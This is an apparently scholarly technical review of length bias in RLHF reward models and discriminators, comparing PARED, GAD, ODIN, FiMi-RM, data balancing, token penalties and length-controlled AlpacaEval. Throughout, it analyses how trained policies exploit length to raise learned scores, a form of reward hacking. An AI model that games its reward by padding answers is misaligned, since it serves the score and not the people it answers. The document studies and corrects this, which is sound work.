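The first version of the PARED paper, from July 2026, leaves length out of its main feature set whether or not the discriminator is refitted. It says that refitting may change the weight on length as the policy changes, but "does not make length an appropriate alignment target". The revision, in a copy dated 22 October 2026, keeps length as one of the eight features, refits the discriminator, and uses the matched runs to test whether refitting suppresses the shortcut.

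Both versions could be right, because the first makes a claim about what a designer should want and the revision reports what happened in training. The first version offers little argument for its claim beyond the frozen discriminator's heavy reliance on length. The claim can be reconstructed from four premises:

1. Refitting changes the weight on length but leaves length in the score.
2. The weight settles when the policy's answers are as long as the demonstrators'.
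3. The demonstrators' length may be incidental to what makes their answers good.
4. Matching that length overall does not give each prompt an answer of the right length.

Refitting keeps length as part of the score but can reverse the sign of its weight. In the matched runs, that reversal was enough to stop the runaway growth in answer length. Someone who worries only about answers growing without limit could therefore accept that length stays in the score and see no need to remove it.

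The claim about where the weight settles is exact in the example with normal distributions, where length is the only feature and the discriminator is always up to date, but only approximate in general. In practice, PARED's policy moved away from the demonstrators' length during training, and GAD's students overshot their teacher's length. This slightly strengthens the case against relying on refitting, because even a designer who wants the demonstrators' length will not reliably get it.

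Whether the length of the demonstrations is incidental depends on how they were written. GPT-5.1 wrote PARED's demonstrations by following instructions. The instructions for adults included "Be concise but not terse", and those for children included "Do not be overly brief; provide thorough explanations." Both sets also included an instruction to use the model's usual level of verbosity. The lengths therefore partly reflect what the designers asked for and partly reflect GPT-5.1's habits. Another model given the same instructions would probably have written demonstrations of a different length, and refitting would then have pulled the policy toward that length.

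A defender of the revision can reply that matching the demonstrations' length may be a legitimate part of imitating them. If the designers want children to get simple but thorough explanations, a one-line answer fails to meet that goal.

VARL gives a clearer case, in which the model repairs faulty programs. Programmers usually want a repair to leave the rest of the code alone, and human repairs tend to be small. A policy trained only to pass the tests rewrote whole functions, even though it was prompted not to. Adding the discriminator brought its edits close in size to human ones, while accuracy rose from 50% to 65%. Edit size is a valid target here because programmers care about it directly.

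Even in this case, a policy trained on the discriminator's reward alone learned to make small edits but did not become more accurate. Damani and colleagues suggest that edit size is easier to imitate because it is directly visible in the demonstrations, whereas correctness is only implicit. Length is easier to imitate than helpfulness for the same reason.

The premise that length is incidental holds for only some tasks. A discriminator's labels can't be used to tell which ones, because they identify who wrote each answer but not the reason for its length.

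Suppose half the prompts ask why bread goes stale and have 80-token demonstrations, while the other half ask for a full plan for storing bread and have 984-token demonstrations. The average demonstration is 532 tokens long. A policy that always writes 532 tokens matches that average, but PARED's squared term would still distinguish it from the demonstrations because its lengths don't vary.

A policy that gave the short question 984 tokens and the plan 80 would match both the mean and the mean square. PARED's products of length and topic could detect the swap if the two kinds of question had different topics, but here both are about bread. The short plans would probably get low helpfulness ratings, so the discriminator would still detect a difference. A smaller mismatch, such as 200 unnecessary tokens on simple questions and 200 too few on some hard ones, might go undetected.

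This weakness belongs to PARED's features and is not a general consequence of refitting. GAD's discriminator receives the prompt and compares two answers to it. Ma and colleagues show that the best such score is

log(τ(y | x) / q(y | x)) + c(x),

where τ is the teacher's distribution, q is the distribution of the student answers used for fitting, and c(x) is a constant for each prompt. A discriminator of this kind could in principle learn the right length for every prompt, insofar as the teacher's own lengths are right. The overshoot in GAD's average lengths suggests that the trained discriminators fall well short of this ideal.

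The first version's conclusion therefore holds, but more narrowly. Refitting removes the reward for making responses ever longer, and for some tasks the demonstrators' length is worth matching. The designer has to use knowledge of the task to decide whether to match it, because refitting would push responses just as strongly toward a length that nobody wanted.

### Why a stable score need not be a good one

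*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies models whose use changes the data they are later applied to. For example, a bank's forecasts of default affect the interest rates it charges, which in turn affect who defaults. The usual response is to retrain on the new data and repeat. The paper calls a model performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so that retraining leaves it unchanged.

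They prove that repeated retraining converges to such a point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data don't shift too much when the model changes. If the data shift too much, retraining may never converge, as in the example above when h is greater than 2. They also show that a stable model, meaning one that retraining would leave unchanged, need not have the lowest error once its effect on the data is counted.

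A refitted discriminator fits this description, with the policy's answers as the data that react. Suppose every demonstration consists of 400 useful tokens followed by a 132-token recap that no reader wants, and the policy learns to reproduce both. The discriminator then does no better than chance and refitting changes nothing, so the system is stable even though readers still have to get through the recap in every answer.

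Researchers in strategic classification study how people change their behaviour to get a better decision from a classifier. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020) distinguish gaming, which changes the classifier's decision but not the outcome it is supposed to predict, from improvement, which changes the outcome itself. A student can raise a test score by memorising leaked questions (gaming) or by learning the subject (improvement). Miller et al. prove that designing a classifier that encourages improvement requires solving a non-trivial causal inference problem.

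Refitting the discriminator on newer answers doesn't show whether additional tokens make an answer more useful, because the labels still record only the source of each answer. When the policy's answers grow from 532 tokens to 900, its score falls whether the additional tokens are repetition or a good explanation.

The same applies to features that everyone wants more of. If the policy's helpfulness ratings rise above the demonstrators', a refitted discriminator can put a negative weight on helpfulness and push the ratings back down, because a method designed to match demonstrations tends to penalize improvements on them.

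In PARED this limit may have helped more than it hurt. Wiliński and colleagues also trained the fine-tuned policy without a discriminator, directly maximising the average of its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings. The resulting policy won 73.8% of comparisons with Instruct, down from 79.0% before this training and well below refitted PARED's 85.8%. The ratings come from another language model and are imperfect measures, so matching the demonstrators' level was safer than pushing the ratings as high as possible. This supports matching when the measure is poor, but it doesn't show that the demonstrators' level is the best one.

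### Refitting on new human judgements

Researchers can also refit a reward model by asking people to compare the policy's current answers. The procedure is similar to refitting a discriminator, but the new labels carry different information, as three invented cases illustrate.

| The policy's current answers | Discriminator refitted on who wrote each answer | Reward model refitted on new human comparisons |
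|---|---|---|
| 900 tokens, padded with repetition | Longer answers score lower | Longer answers score lower, if labellers object to the repetition |
| 900 tokens, with useful detail | Longer answers score lower | Longer answers can score higher |
| 532 tokens, with the same useless recap as the demonstrations | Length makes no difference | Answers without the recap can score higher |

The discriminator responds the same way to repetition and useful detail, and it can't detect a fault that the demonstrations share. Human comparisons of new answers can distinguish repetition from useful detail and reveal the shared fault, because people have read and judged the answers. They also include kinds of answer that the policy has only recently learned to write, about which the old comparisons contained little or no information.

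Refitting on new comparisons doesn't automatically remove the length bias. WebGPT's labellers preferred the longer answer in 55.7% of pairs, and labellers with the same leaning would pass it on to every new reward model. The refitted score would improve only where the labellers noticed that the extra text was useless. Labellers who compare two padded answers can't prefer a concise one, so the comparisons need to include some shorter answers, perhaps from an earlier policy.

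## Taking length out of the score

A designer who decides length is not worth matching can remove it from the score. In PARED, this takes one edit because the discriminator uses eight named numeric features. Deleting length also deletes its square and its products with the other seven features, which leaves the logistic regression with 35 of its 44 terms. A reward model that processes the full text has no separate length feature to delete, so its developers have to change the data, the architecture or the loss.

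### Deleting a named feature

Wiliński and colleagues trained policies against discriminators with and without the length value. The table gives each policy's win rate against Instruct, excluding ties.

| Starting policy | Without length, frozen | Without length, refitted | With length, frozen | With length, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 83.2% | 84.6% | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| Fine-tuned | 83.7% | 84.6% | 58.1% | 85.8% |

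With length removed from the score, refitting raised the win rate by 1.4 points starting from Instruct and by 0.9 points starting from the fine-tuned policy. Each figure has a 95% interval of about three points either way, so these differences could be noise. With length kept in the score, refitting raised the fine-tuned policy's win rate by 27.7 points. In these runs, removing length greatly reduced the need to refit.

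The results with and without length come from separate batches of judging, so the paper compares frozen with refitted only within each feature set. Win rates can vary between batches. The fine-tuned baseline won 81.1% of its comparisons with Instruct in the first version of the paper and 79.0% in the revision. Measured from those baselines, the refitted policy gained 3.5 points without length and 6.8 with it, although its final win rates differ by only 1.2 points.

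The batch is less likely to explain the gap between the runs that started from Instruct. With refitting, the policy won 84.6% when the discriminator left out length and 72.1% when it kept it, a difference about six times the shift in the baseline. Runaway length doesn't explain the gap either. When the policy started from Instruct and the frozen discriminator kept length, its responses ended about 90 tokens from the demonstrations' lengths for adults and 50 for children, compared with more than 900 for both in the frozen run from the fine-tuned policy.

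One possible explanation is that the policy could change only a limited amount and used much of that change to match length, leaving less for improving its answers. Another is that the judge prefers answers longer than the demonstrations, and a policy is freer to write these when its score has no length term. Judging all the policies again in one batch and recording the lengths of their answers would help to decide between the two.

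The frozen discriminator still lost accuracy when length was removed. In the first version's run from the fine-tuned policy, the AUC without length fell from 0.608 to 0.426, so by the end the policy's answer outscored the demonstration in about 57% of random pairs. In the matched frozen run with length, the AUC fell to 0.076 while answers grew from 574 tokens to 1,480. The policy trained without length probably pushed some other feature or features past their level in the demonstrations. This overshoot was much milder than the one in length, and it seems to have done little harm, since the policy's win rate was 83.7%.

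### What the length ablation measured

The first version's appendix also contains a length ablation, which fits a frozen discriminator to length and the five topic proportions, without the ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness. Its largest weights are on length, length squared and products of length with a topic. This is the discriminator whose scores had correlations of 0.92 to 0.98 with length. Because it had no measure of quality, it could put weight only on length and topic. The ablation therefore shows how well length separates the demonstrations from the policy's answers, but it gives little evidence of how much PARED's usual discriminator relies on length.

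The revision gives the weights of the full frozen discriminator, which allow a rough estimate. Let ℓ be length divided by 2,048, and let h and s be the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings divided by 10. For adults, the log-odds that an answer is a demonstration change with ℓ at the rate

2.57 + 5.51ℓ − 1.78h + 2.68s,

leaving out the products of length with topics. For a 532-token answer with both ratings at 9 out of 10, the rate is 4.8, so 200 extra tokens add about 0.47 to the log-odds. That would raise D from 0.50 to 0.62. The same calculation for the child discriminator gives 0.39. Adding the quality ratings did not remove the incentive to write more.

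### Prediction and selection

The two versions of the paper also allow a rough comparison of best-of-16 selection with and without length. In the first version, which left length out, the discriminators had an AUC of 0.849 with both audiences pooled, and the judge preferred their picks to a random other candidate in 63.4% of comparisons. In the revision, which included length, the pooled AUC was higher, at 0.875, but the win rate was lower, at 58.2%.

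Length could produce this pattern. Token count can help distinguish GPT-5.1's answers from GPT-OSS-20B's without helping to pick the best of sixteen GPT-OSS-20B answers, because the longest of those may be one that repeats itself. A control experiment in the revision also suggests that much of the high AUC comes from differences between the two models. When GPT-5.1 wrote both sets of answers, one with the instructions for demonstrations and one with neutral instructions, the pooled AUC was only 0.676.

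This is weak evidence that length makes selection worse, because the two results come from different versions of the paper with separate rounds of judging. The revision's win rate is based on 658 comparisons that did not end in a tie. If the first version had about as many, the 5.2-point gap is about 1.9 standard errors and could be due to chance. A controlled test would fit both discriminators to the same answers, use each to pick from the same sixteen candidates, and have the judge compare the two picks.

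### Other features that carry length

A score computed without a length value can still depend on length through features that vary with it. PARED's instructions for rating helpfulness favor completeness, so a longer answer can get a higher rating by covering more. A longer answer can also include more topics, which changes its topic proportions.

An invented example shows how another feature takes over the weight. Suppose that a discriminator uses only length and a helpfulness rating, both measured in standard deviations, and that the two have a correlation of 0.6 within each source. The demonstrations are longer by 1 on average. Their ratings are higher by 0.6, but only because longer answers get higher ratings. If both features follow normal distributions with the same spread in the two sources, the best weights on length and helpfulness, w_L and w_H, satisfy

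w_L + 0.6 w_H = 1

0.6 w_L + w_H = 0.6.

The fitted score puts a weight of 1 on length and 0 on helpfulness. If the designer deletes length and refits, the weight on helpfulness rises to 0.6, because the helpfulness rating is now the only input that carries information about length. The covariance between score and length, which sets how fast answers grow, falls by about two-thirds, from 1 to 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

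Deleting the length feature is less effective when there are more other features. With five ratings that each correlate at 0.6 with length and are otherwise unrelated, the covariance falls only to 0.74. In this set-up, the remaining covariance equals the share of the variance in length that the other features can predict. A text embedding is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that a language model computes from an answer. If those numbers predict length almost perfectly, deleting a separate token count changes almost nothing.

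Deleting the length value still changes how padding affects the score. The original discriminator in the example gives a higher score for every extra token. Without the length value, repeating a sentence raises the score only if it also raises the helpfulness rating, which depends on whether the rater mistakes repetition for completeness. A discriminator that works from text can get a similar benefit from summaries, as in VARL's story-writing runs, though a longer story may have a longer summary.

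### Balancing the preference data

Some methods for text reward models try to eliminate the correlation between score and length. Others try to stop extra words alone from raising the score, and accept any correlation that comes from better content.

Balancing the data is the oldest and simplest approach. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues grouped preference pairs by the difference in length between the two answers, in steps of 10 tokens. They then discarded pairs until each group had as many pairs where the longer answer was preferred as pairs where the shorter one was. For example, if the preferred answer was about 20 tokens longer in 300 pairs and about 20 tokens shorter in 200, they would drop 100 of the 300. After balancing, the longer answer is the preferred one only half the time.

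They also tried random pairing, which added 25% more pairs to the data. Each new pair marks the rejected answer to a prompt as better than the preferred answer to some other prompt. This teaches the reward model that an answer has to fit its question. It probably also weakens the length bias, because preferred answers are slightly longer on average and the new pairs always mark them as worse.

The table compares the resulting reward models and the policies that PPO trained on them. Before PPO, answers averaged 100 tokens on WebGPT, 203 on Stack and 59 on RLCD.

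| Training data | Within-prompt correlation (WebGPT / Stack / RLCD) | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Mean tokens after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.72 / 0.55 / 0.67 | 61.5% / 70% / 80% | 230 / 257 / 94 |
| Balanced | −0.13 / −0.09 / 0.62 | 52.6% / 61.9% / 73.1% | none reported / 148 / 82 |
| Random pairing added | 0.35 / 0.37 / 0.43 | 62.5% / 72.6% / 80% | 139 / 256 / 112 |

On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation but left the reward model barely better than chance. A random score would also be uncorrelated with length, so a correlation of −0.13 isn't much of a success. The best result was on Stack, where PPO with the balanced reward model shortened answers from 203 tokens to 148, and simulated annotators preferred them to ordinary PPO's answers in 57% of comparisons. A preference for longer answers can't easily explain this, since ordinary PPO's answers averaged 257 tokens.

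On RLCD, the correlation barely changed. One possible reason is that balancing stops length from predicting the label, but length can still correlate with features that do predict it. Suppose the preferred answers in the balanced data are long because they offer detail, while an equal number of rejected ones are long because they ramble. The reward model learns to favour detail. If the policy seldom rambles, its longer answers are mostly detailed, so score and length rise together again.

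Random pairing kept the reward models accurate, but its effect on the policies was uneven. On WebGPT, the correlation between length and score halved, and PPO's answers became much shorter. On RLCD, the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.43, yet PPO's answers were longer than ordinary PPO's (112 tokens compared with 94) and won only 44% of comparisons with them. A lower correlation before PPO training does not guarantee shorter answers afterwards, perhaps because the new scores varied more widely.

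These experiments measured the correlation between the reward model's score and answer length before anyone trained a policy against that model. The results include how long the policies' answers became, but not whether score and length were still uncorrelated among those answers.

### Pairs that vary one thing at a time

Balancing can only choose among the pairs already in the data, whereas counterfactual augmentation creates new ones. In some of the new pairs, the answers have the same content but different lengths. For the question about stale bread, such a pair could match the 80-token explanation with a 160-token version with every point repeated. In others, the answers have the same length but different content, so the explanation could be paired with an 80-token answer that gives mould as the cause.

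The content decides the label for the second kind. For the first, developers can mark the shorter answer as better or mark the pair as a tie. If Δ is the difference between the two scores, a tie adds

−½ log σ(Δ) − ½ log σ(−Δ)

to the Bradley–Terry loss. This is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 0.81 when they differ by 1 and 1.13 when they differ by 2. Fitting therefore pushes the reward model to give padded and concise versions the same score. Marking the shorter answer as better teaches it to penalise length, which risks the overcorrection that *One Bias After Another* found in some reward models trained on curated data.

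This method applies the padding test during fitting, so it targets the direct effect of extra words and not other causes of the correlation between length and score. A reward model that scored only content would do well on both kinds of pair, but its scores would still rise with length where better answers need more words.

The weak point is the rewriting, because if one language model pads all the answers, the reward model can learn to recognise that model's padding without learning to ignore padding in general. Held-out pairs from the same rewriter wouldn't reveal the problem, but during training a policy might learn to produce a different kind of filler that still raises its score. A better check is to run the condensing version of the padding test on long answers from the trained policy.

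### A second output for length

ODIN, a 2024 method, gives the reward model two output heads, each of which computes one number from the same internal representation of the answer.

1. The sum of the two numbers has to predict the preferences, through the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.
2. An added loss pushes one head toward a high Pearson correlation with length and the other toward a correlation of zero.
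3. When fitting ends, the developers discard the length head and train the policy on the other.

The length head is useful during fitting because the labels depend slightly on length, and it can account for that part of the preferences while the other head learns the rest. But ODIN controls only the linear correlation between score and length, measured on the answers in the fitting data. Suppose a score rises as answers grow from 0 to 100 tokens, then falls by the same amount from 100 to 200. If answer lengths are spread evenly across that range, the linear correlation is zero, but a policy that writes 40-token answers can still raise its score by making them longer.

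### Fitting the length curve

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2026) presents FiMi-RM, a method that learns the shape of the length bias before correcting for it. The curve that Zhao and colleagues fitted to the bias flattened at about 100 tokens. They trained the reward model in three stages, which took 938 steps in total.

1. For 480 steps, the reward model trains on preferences in the ordinary way and picks up its usual bias.
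2. For 240 steps, the reward model stays fixed while a small network f, with about 6,400 parameters, learns to predict its score from the answer's length alone. Training maximises the size of the correlation between the prediction f(L) and the score s.
3. For the last 218 steps, the two take turns every eight steps. The reward model minimises the Bradley–Terry loss plus |ρ(s, f(L))|, and the small network then adjusts to whatever dependence on length remains.

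The method does not subtract the fitted curve from the score. It retrains the reward model until its scores no longer follow the curve. Among all functions of length, the one with the highest correlation with the score is the mean score at each length, E[s | L], and the square of that correlation is

Var(E[s | L]) / Var(s).

If this penalty is zero, the reward model's mean score is the same at every length, so it cannot rise and fall as in the example above. If f is a straight line, the penalty reduces to the ordinary correlation between score and length, which is the constraint on ODIN's second head.

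The tests give little support to the claim that the shape of the curve matters. In best-of-8 selection, FiMi-RM had a length-adjusted win rate of 72.6% against the starting model, compared with 71.7% for a version with a straight line and 67.1% for one with a polynomial. The polynomial version did worse than the ordinary reward model, so a curve more flexible than a line can make the correction worse.

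Zhao and colleagues also retested ODIN. The table gives their results with Qwen2.5-7B. Answer lengths are in characters, and length-adjusted win rates against the starting model are in brackets.

| Reward model | Accuracy, preferred answer longer | Accuracy, preferred answer shorter | Best-of-8 | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 638 (68.3%) | 1,089 (58.6%) | 1,285 (58.8%) |
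| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 512 (71.4%) | 1,044 (58.9%) | not tested |
| FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 543 (72.6%) | 757 (62.2%) | 999 (67.4%) |

On held-out pairs, the gap between the two accuracies was 23.8 points for the ordinary reward model, 19.1 for ODIN and 7.9 for FiMi-RM. With Gemma2-9B, the gaps were 33.2, 20.1 and 2.7. FiMi-RM's overall accuracy stayed within a point of the ordinary reward model's for both base models, because its gains on one kind of pair roughly offset its losses on the other.

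ODIN's effect on length also depends on how the score is used. In best-of-8 selection, ODIN shortened the chosen answers by about a fifth. For DPO, the researchers used each reward model to relabel 8,000 existing pairs and trained a policy on the new labels. The policy trained on ODIN's labels wrote answers only 4% shorter than the one trained on the ordinary reward model's labels. Neither test lets a policy write new answers in response to the score.

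The GRPO run provides the best evidence here that a correction can keep working during on-policy optimisation. Answers were 22% shorter with FiMi-RM than with the ordinary reward model. The unadjusted win rate rose from 72.7% to 75.9%, so the improvement does not depend on the adjustment for length. However, there was only one run of each kind, and the paper doesn't report the correlation between score and length in either policy's answers. The shorter answers could mean that the correlation stayed near zero, or that it returned late in training.

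Shorter answers may not account for all of the gains. When the researchers trained on RLHFlow, a more varied collection of preferences from eight sources, FiMi-RM raised the length-adjusted win rate in best-of-8 selection from 62.0% to 66.6%. The selected answers were only 2% shorter, at 1,595 characters instead of 1,627. The correction may have helped the reward model judge content or changed which prompts got long answers.

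FiMi-RM's penalty has a weakness as preparation for GRPO, which compares answers to the same prompt. The penalty uses a correlation pooled over the prompts in a batch, which can be zero while the within-prompt correlation stays positive. Developers could bring the pooled correlation closer to the within-prompt one by correlating differences in score with differences in length across preference pairs, which cancels each prompt's offset. They could also repeat the fitting on fresh answers during policy training, since the second stage doesn't require preference labels.

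Even a perfect correction of this kind removes some credit for useful detail when adding detail takes more words. Suppose that a reader values only detail, and that detail and length, both measured in standard deviations, have a correlation of 0.6. The score "detail minus 0.6 times length" then has no correlation with length. An answer that is one standard deviation longer and has the usual 0.6 standard deviations of extra detail scores no higher than before, so the policy can raise its score only by giving more detail than is usual in the data for an answer of that length. That incentive is sensible for someone who asked why bread goes stale, but a baker who needs a full storage plan would want the longer answer to score higher even if it had only the usual amount of detail for its length.

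## Controlling length in training and evaluation

Removing the effect of length from a score also removes some credit for useful detail, so some designers keep that effect and control response length directly. The simplest way is to penalize the policy for every token it writes.

### A charge per token

With a length penalty, the reward becomes s − cL, where s is the learned score, L is the length in tokens and c is the penalty per token. The penalty exactly offsets the gain from padding only where padding raises the score by c per token. In the invented example below, padding adds 0.002 per token to the score up to 300 tokens, the length of the longest answers in the old data, and 0.005 per token beyond that.

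| Length in tokens | Score | Score after a charge of 0.002 | Score after a charge of 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| 300 | 0.6 | 0.0 | −1.2 |
| 400 | 1.1 | 0.3 | −1.3 |
| 600 | 2.1 | 0.9 | −1.5 |

A designer who measures the slope of reward against length on the old data will set the per-token penalty c to 0.002, and a check on the same data will show that padding no longer raises the reward. But some of the policy's answers will still run past 300 tokens, perhaps because a question needs a longer answer. Past 300 tokens, each extra token adds 0.003 to the reward even after the penalty, so length starts to grow again.

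A penalty of 0.006 per token prevents this growth in length, but it also gives the shortest answer the highest score and discourages useful content. For example, if advice on freezing bread takes 100 tokens and raises the score by a total of 0.5, the penalty subtracts 0.6, so the policy learns to leave the advice out.

The slope of score against length can also fall as responses get longer. The curve that Zhao and colleagues fitted rose up to about 100 tokens and then flattened. A length penalty matched to the steep part would push 300-token answers back toward 100 tokens, even though the extra length no longer raised the score.

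With a refitted discriminator, a fixed penalty of c per token lowers the mean length at which the policy settles. In the earlier example with normal distributions, the slope of the log-odds with respect to length was (m_demo − m_policy)/v. If the reward is the log-odds minus the penalty, the policy settles when this slope equals c, which gives a mean length of m_demo − cv. With v = 40,000 and c = 0.002, the policy would settle at 452 tokens instead of the demonstrators' 532.

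### Changes to PPO tested in 2023

Singhal and colleagues tested four ways of controlling length during PPO without changing the reward model:

- A stronger KL penalty, with β at 0.12 instead of 0.04. Larger values hampered convergence.
- A length penalty, which adds (1 − L/N) · σ to the reward. N is a maximum length, and σ is a moving average of the standard deviation of rewards in a batch, so N tokens cost one standard deviation.
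- Omission of long answers. The program replaces any answer above a length threshold with a random one from the batch, so no update encourages the long answer.
- Reward scaling, which subtracts a moving average of the rewards and divides by σ.

Each cell below gives the mean length in tokens, the share of simulated comparisons won against standard PPO, and the mean reward in brackets. Rewards are comparable only within a column.

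| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 100, 42% (−0.45) | 203, 42% (0.05) | 59, 37% (4.4) |
| Standard PPO | 230, 50% (0.25) | 257, 50% (0.74) | 94, 50% (5.5) |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120, 45% (−0.06) | 250, 45% (0.30) | 97, 43% (5.2) |
| Length penalty | failed | failed | 72, 44% (5.2) |
| Long answers omitted | 127, 48% (−0.13) | failed | failed |
| Reward scaling | 128, 49% (−0.05) | 249, 46% (0.40) | 82, 41% (5.0) |

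In four of the twelve runs, the reward did not rise during training. Seven of the other eight produced shorter answers than standard PPO. All eight produced longer answers than the starting policy and reached lower rewards than standard PPO.

On WebGPT, reward scaling removed about 100 tokens per answer, and the simulated annotators showed no significant preference for either version. The same was true of omitting long answers. A designer paying per token might accept that trade, although it was less favourable on the other two datasets.

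A stronger KL penalty didn't reliably make the gains depend less on length. The share of the reward gain independent of length rose slightly on Stack, from 53.4% to 56.5%, but fell on RLCD, from 27.2% to 19.1%. Reward scaling partly acts like changing the KL penalty, because dividing the reward by a nearly constant σ has the same effect on the penalised objective as multiplying the KL coefficient β by σ.

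Singhal and colleagues interpret the failed runs as further evidence of how much PPO relied on length. If most of the available reward comes from longer answers, a policy that cannot lengthen its answers has little left to gain. Stricter constraints generally made convergence worse.

### Answers that become too short

Training can also make answers too short. In *Beyond Monolithic Rewards*, Gulhane and Indurthi (2025) trained models to answer questions about images, including many maths problems. A program checked answers where it could, and open-ended answers received a learned score. As the accuracy reward rose during training, answers steadily shrank until they were shorter than the fine-tuned baseline's and often incomplete. The loss may be part of the cause, as in Meta's content-moderation run.

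Their correction compares answers to the same question. Let L_min be the length of the shortest correct answer in the group. Each incorrect answer of length L then receives an extra reward of

−min(max(L_min − L, 0), P_max),

where P_max is the largest penalty allowed. If the correct answers have 120 and 200 tokens and the incorrect ones have 60 and 150, only the 60-token answer loses reward. A short correct answer never does.

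With this correction, answer length stopped declining during training. The minimum adapts to the question, because easy questions have short correct answers. But a group with no correct answers has no minimum, so the correction can't apply to the hardest questions. The formula measures the shortfall in units of length, so with a P_max of 1, an answer one token short would get the same penalty as one a hundred tokens short.

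### Giving the score a length instruction

A reward model can only favour different lengths for different requests if its score depends on the prompt. Cai and colleagues tested six reward models on preference pairs after replacing each prompt with an empty one. Accuracy was 58% to 65% with empty prompts and 56% to 64% with the real ones, and the models favoured the same answer either way in about nine out of ten pairs. The preferred answer was the longer one in 59.8% of these pairs, so a model could get most of this accuracy from length alone.

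The six models also did no better than chance at choosing the answer that met a stated length limit. To address this, the team proposed response-conditioned Bradley–Terry modelling, which holds the answer fixed and compares two prompts.

1. Take a preferred answer y_c and add a length limit that it breaks to its prompt x, giving x₁. The answer should score higher with x than with x₁.
2. Take a rejected answer y_r and add a limit that it meets to its prompt, giving x₂. The answer should score higher with x₂ than with x.

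The formulas are the usual ones with the roles of prompt and answer exchanged:

P(x preferred to x₁ | y_c) = σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x₁, y_c))

P(x₂ preferred to x | y_r) = σ(r(x₂, y_r) − r(x, y_r)).

For example, a 300-word answer about bread should score lower when the prompt asks for at most 150 words. Training minimises the negative logarithms of these probabilities, and the data also include the original preference pairs.

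Both sides of each new pair contain the same answer, so length alone can't predict the label, and the reward model has to compare the length with the instruction. However, any bonus that depends only on length cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, so the new pairs don't directly train the model to drop a length bonus it learned from the original pairs. Cai and colleagues hypothesise that learning to judge length explicitly reduces the model's implicit bias.

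Another weakness of the pairs is that preferred answers always break the added limit and rejected answers always meet it, so the model could partly predict the label from an answer's quality. Using both kinds of limit with both kinds of answer would prevent this.

In their conference summary, Cai and colleagues report that the resulting reward models judged quality better than those trained with ODIN or random pairing across several model families. Policies trained with the DPO version had the highest win rates for quality and wrote shorter answers than those trained with competing methods.

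This method treats length as part of quality when the user asks for a particular length. It helps less with a prompt such as "plan my bread storage", which needs a long answer but doesn't specify a length.

### Restoring credit for length on some queries

Adaptive length bias mitigation infers how much length should count from the prompt itself. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, give the reward model three outputs: a quality score q, a length score ℓ and a weight p that depends only on the prompt. The reward is

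q(x, y) + p(x) · ℓ(x, y).

Training separates q from the length score ℓ much as ODIN separates its two heads, but this method keeps ℓ after training and weights it by p. If p is 0.1 for the question about why bread goes stale and 0.8 for the storage plan, the same difference in ℓ counts eight times as much for the plan.

Bu and colleagues split their held-out pairs into "length-sensitive" and "length-neutral" groups by comparing the lengths of the two answers. In these groups, people apparently preferred the longer and the shorter answer, respectively. The table includes the difference in accuracy between the two groups, which *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) uses to measure a judge's length bias. The starting policy's answers averaged 198 tokens.

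| Reward model | Accuracy, all pairs | Length-sensitive | Length-neutral | Difference | Policy's mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 80.6% | 35.8% | +44.7 | 261 |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 55.7% | 62.8% | −7.1 | 125 |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 54.9% | 61.0% | −6.0 | 206 |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | +16.1 | 228 |

Data balancing overcorrected, making the policy's answers 37% shorter than at the start. GPT-4o preferred these answers to the ordinary policy's in 25% of comparisons and preferred the ordinary policy's in 45%. The adaptive policy won 37% of its comparisons and lost 28%, with the rest tied, and its answers were also shorter than the ordinary policy's. The adaptive reward model's scores had almost no correlation with length across all answers (−0.02), but the 16-point difference suggests that length still affects which answer in a pair it scores higher.

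The two kinds of pair record which answer was longer, but not whether the question called for a long answer. A more relevant test used questions from four categories, including cooking and legal advice. The team lengthened or shortened the answers in each pair and measured how much the reward model's accuracy changed. The adaptive model relied more on length in the categories where human ratings rose more with length.

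The adaptive method answers the objection that length is sometimes part of quality, but it relies on the labels to show when. If labellers overrate long legal advice, p will restore that bias along with the legitimate preference. The reward also has no built-in limit on length, so on a query with a high p the policy can still gain by writing more.

### Length-controlled win rates

Designers also have to account for length when they compare trained policies. AlpacaEval uses a GPT-4 model to compare a policy's answers with a baseline model's on 805 instructions. Asking the baseline model for more detail raised its win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 64.3%, and asking it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%.

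Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, correct for this with a logistic regression. They model the log-odds that the judge prefers the policy's answer as

(θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh((L_m − L_b)/sd) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x.

The θ terms represent the general ability of the evaluated model m and the baseline b, and γ_x the difficulty of the instruction x. The middle term represents the effect of the length difference, measured in standard deviations. Because tanh levels off, very large differences add little. Setting the length term to zero after fitting gives the win rate that the regression predicts for answers of equal length.

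Suppose the ability term is −0.2, φ is 0.8 and the policy's answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Without the instruction term, the log-odds are −0.2 + 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.41, which is a win rate of 60%. Removing the length term as well lowers the win rate to 45%.

This correction narrowed the range between the concise and detailed prompts to 41.9–51.6%. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The bootstrap p-value for this improvement was 0.07, so the evidence is suggestive.

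The regression keeps the estimated abilities and instruction difficulties fixed and changes only the length difference. It gives each model one length coefficient φ for all instructions, so 200 extra tokens count the same on a simple question as on a request for a plan. It also treats everything the judge credits to length as undesirable, although a real policy made to write less would often have to drop useful content.

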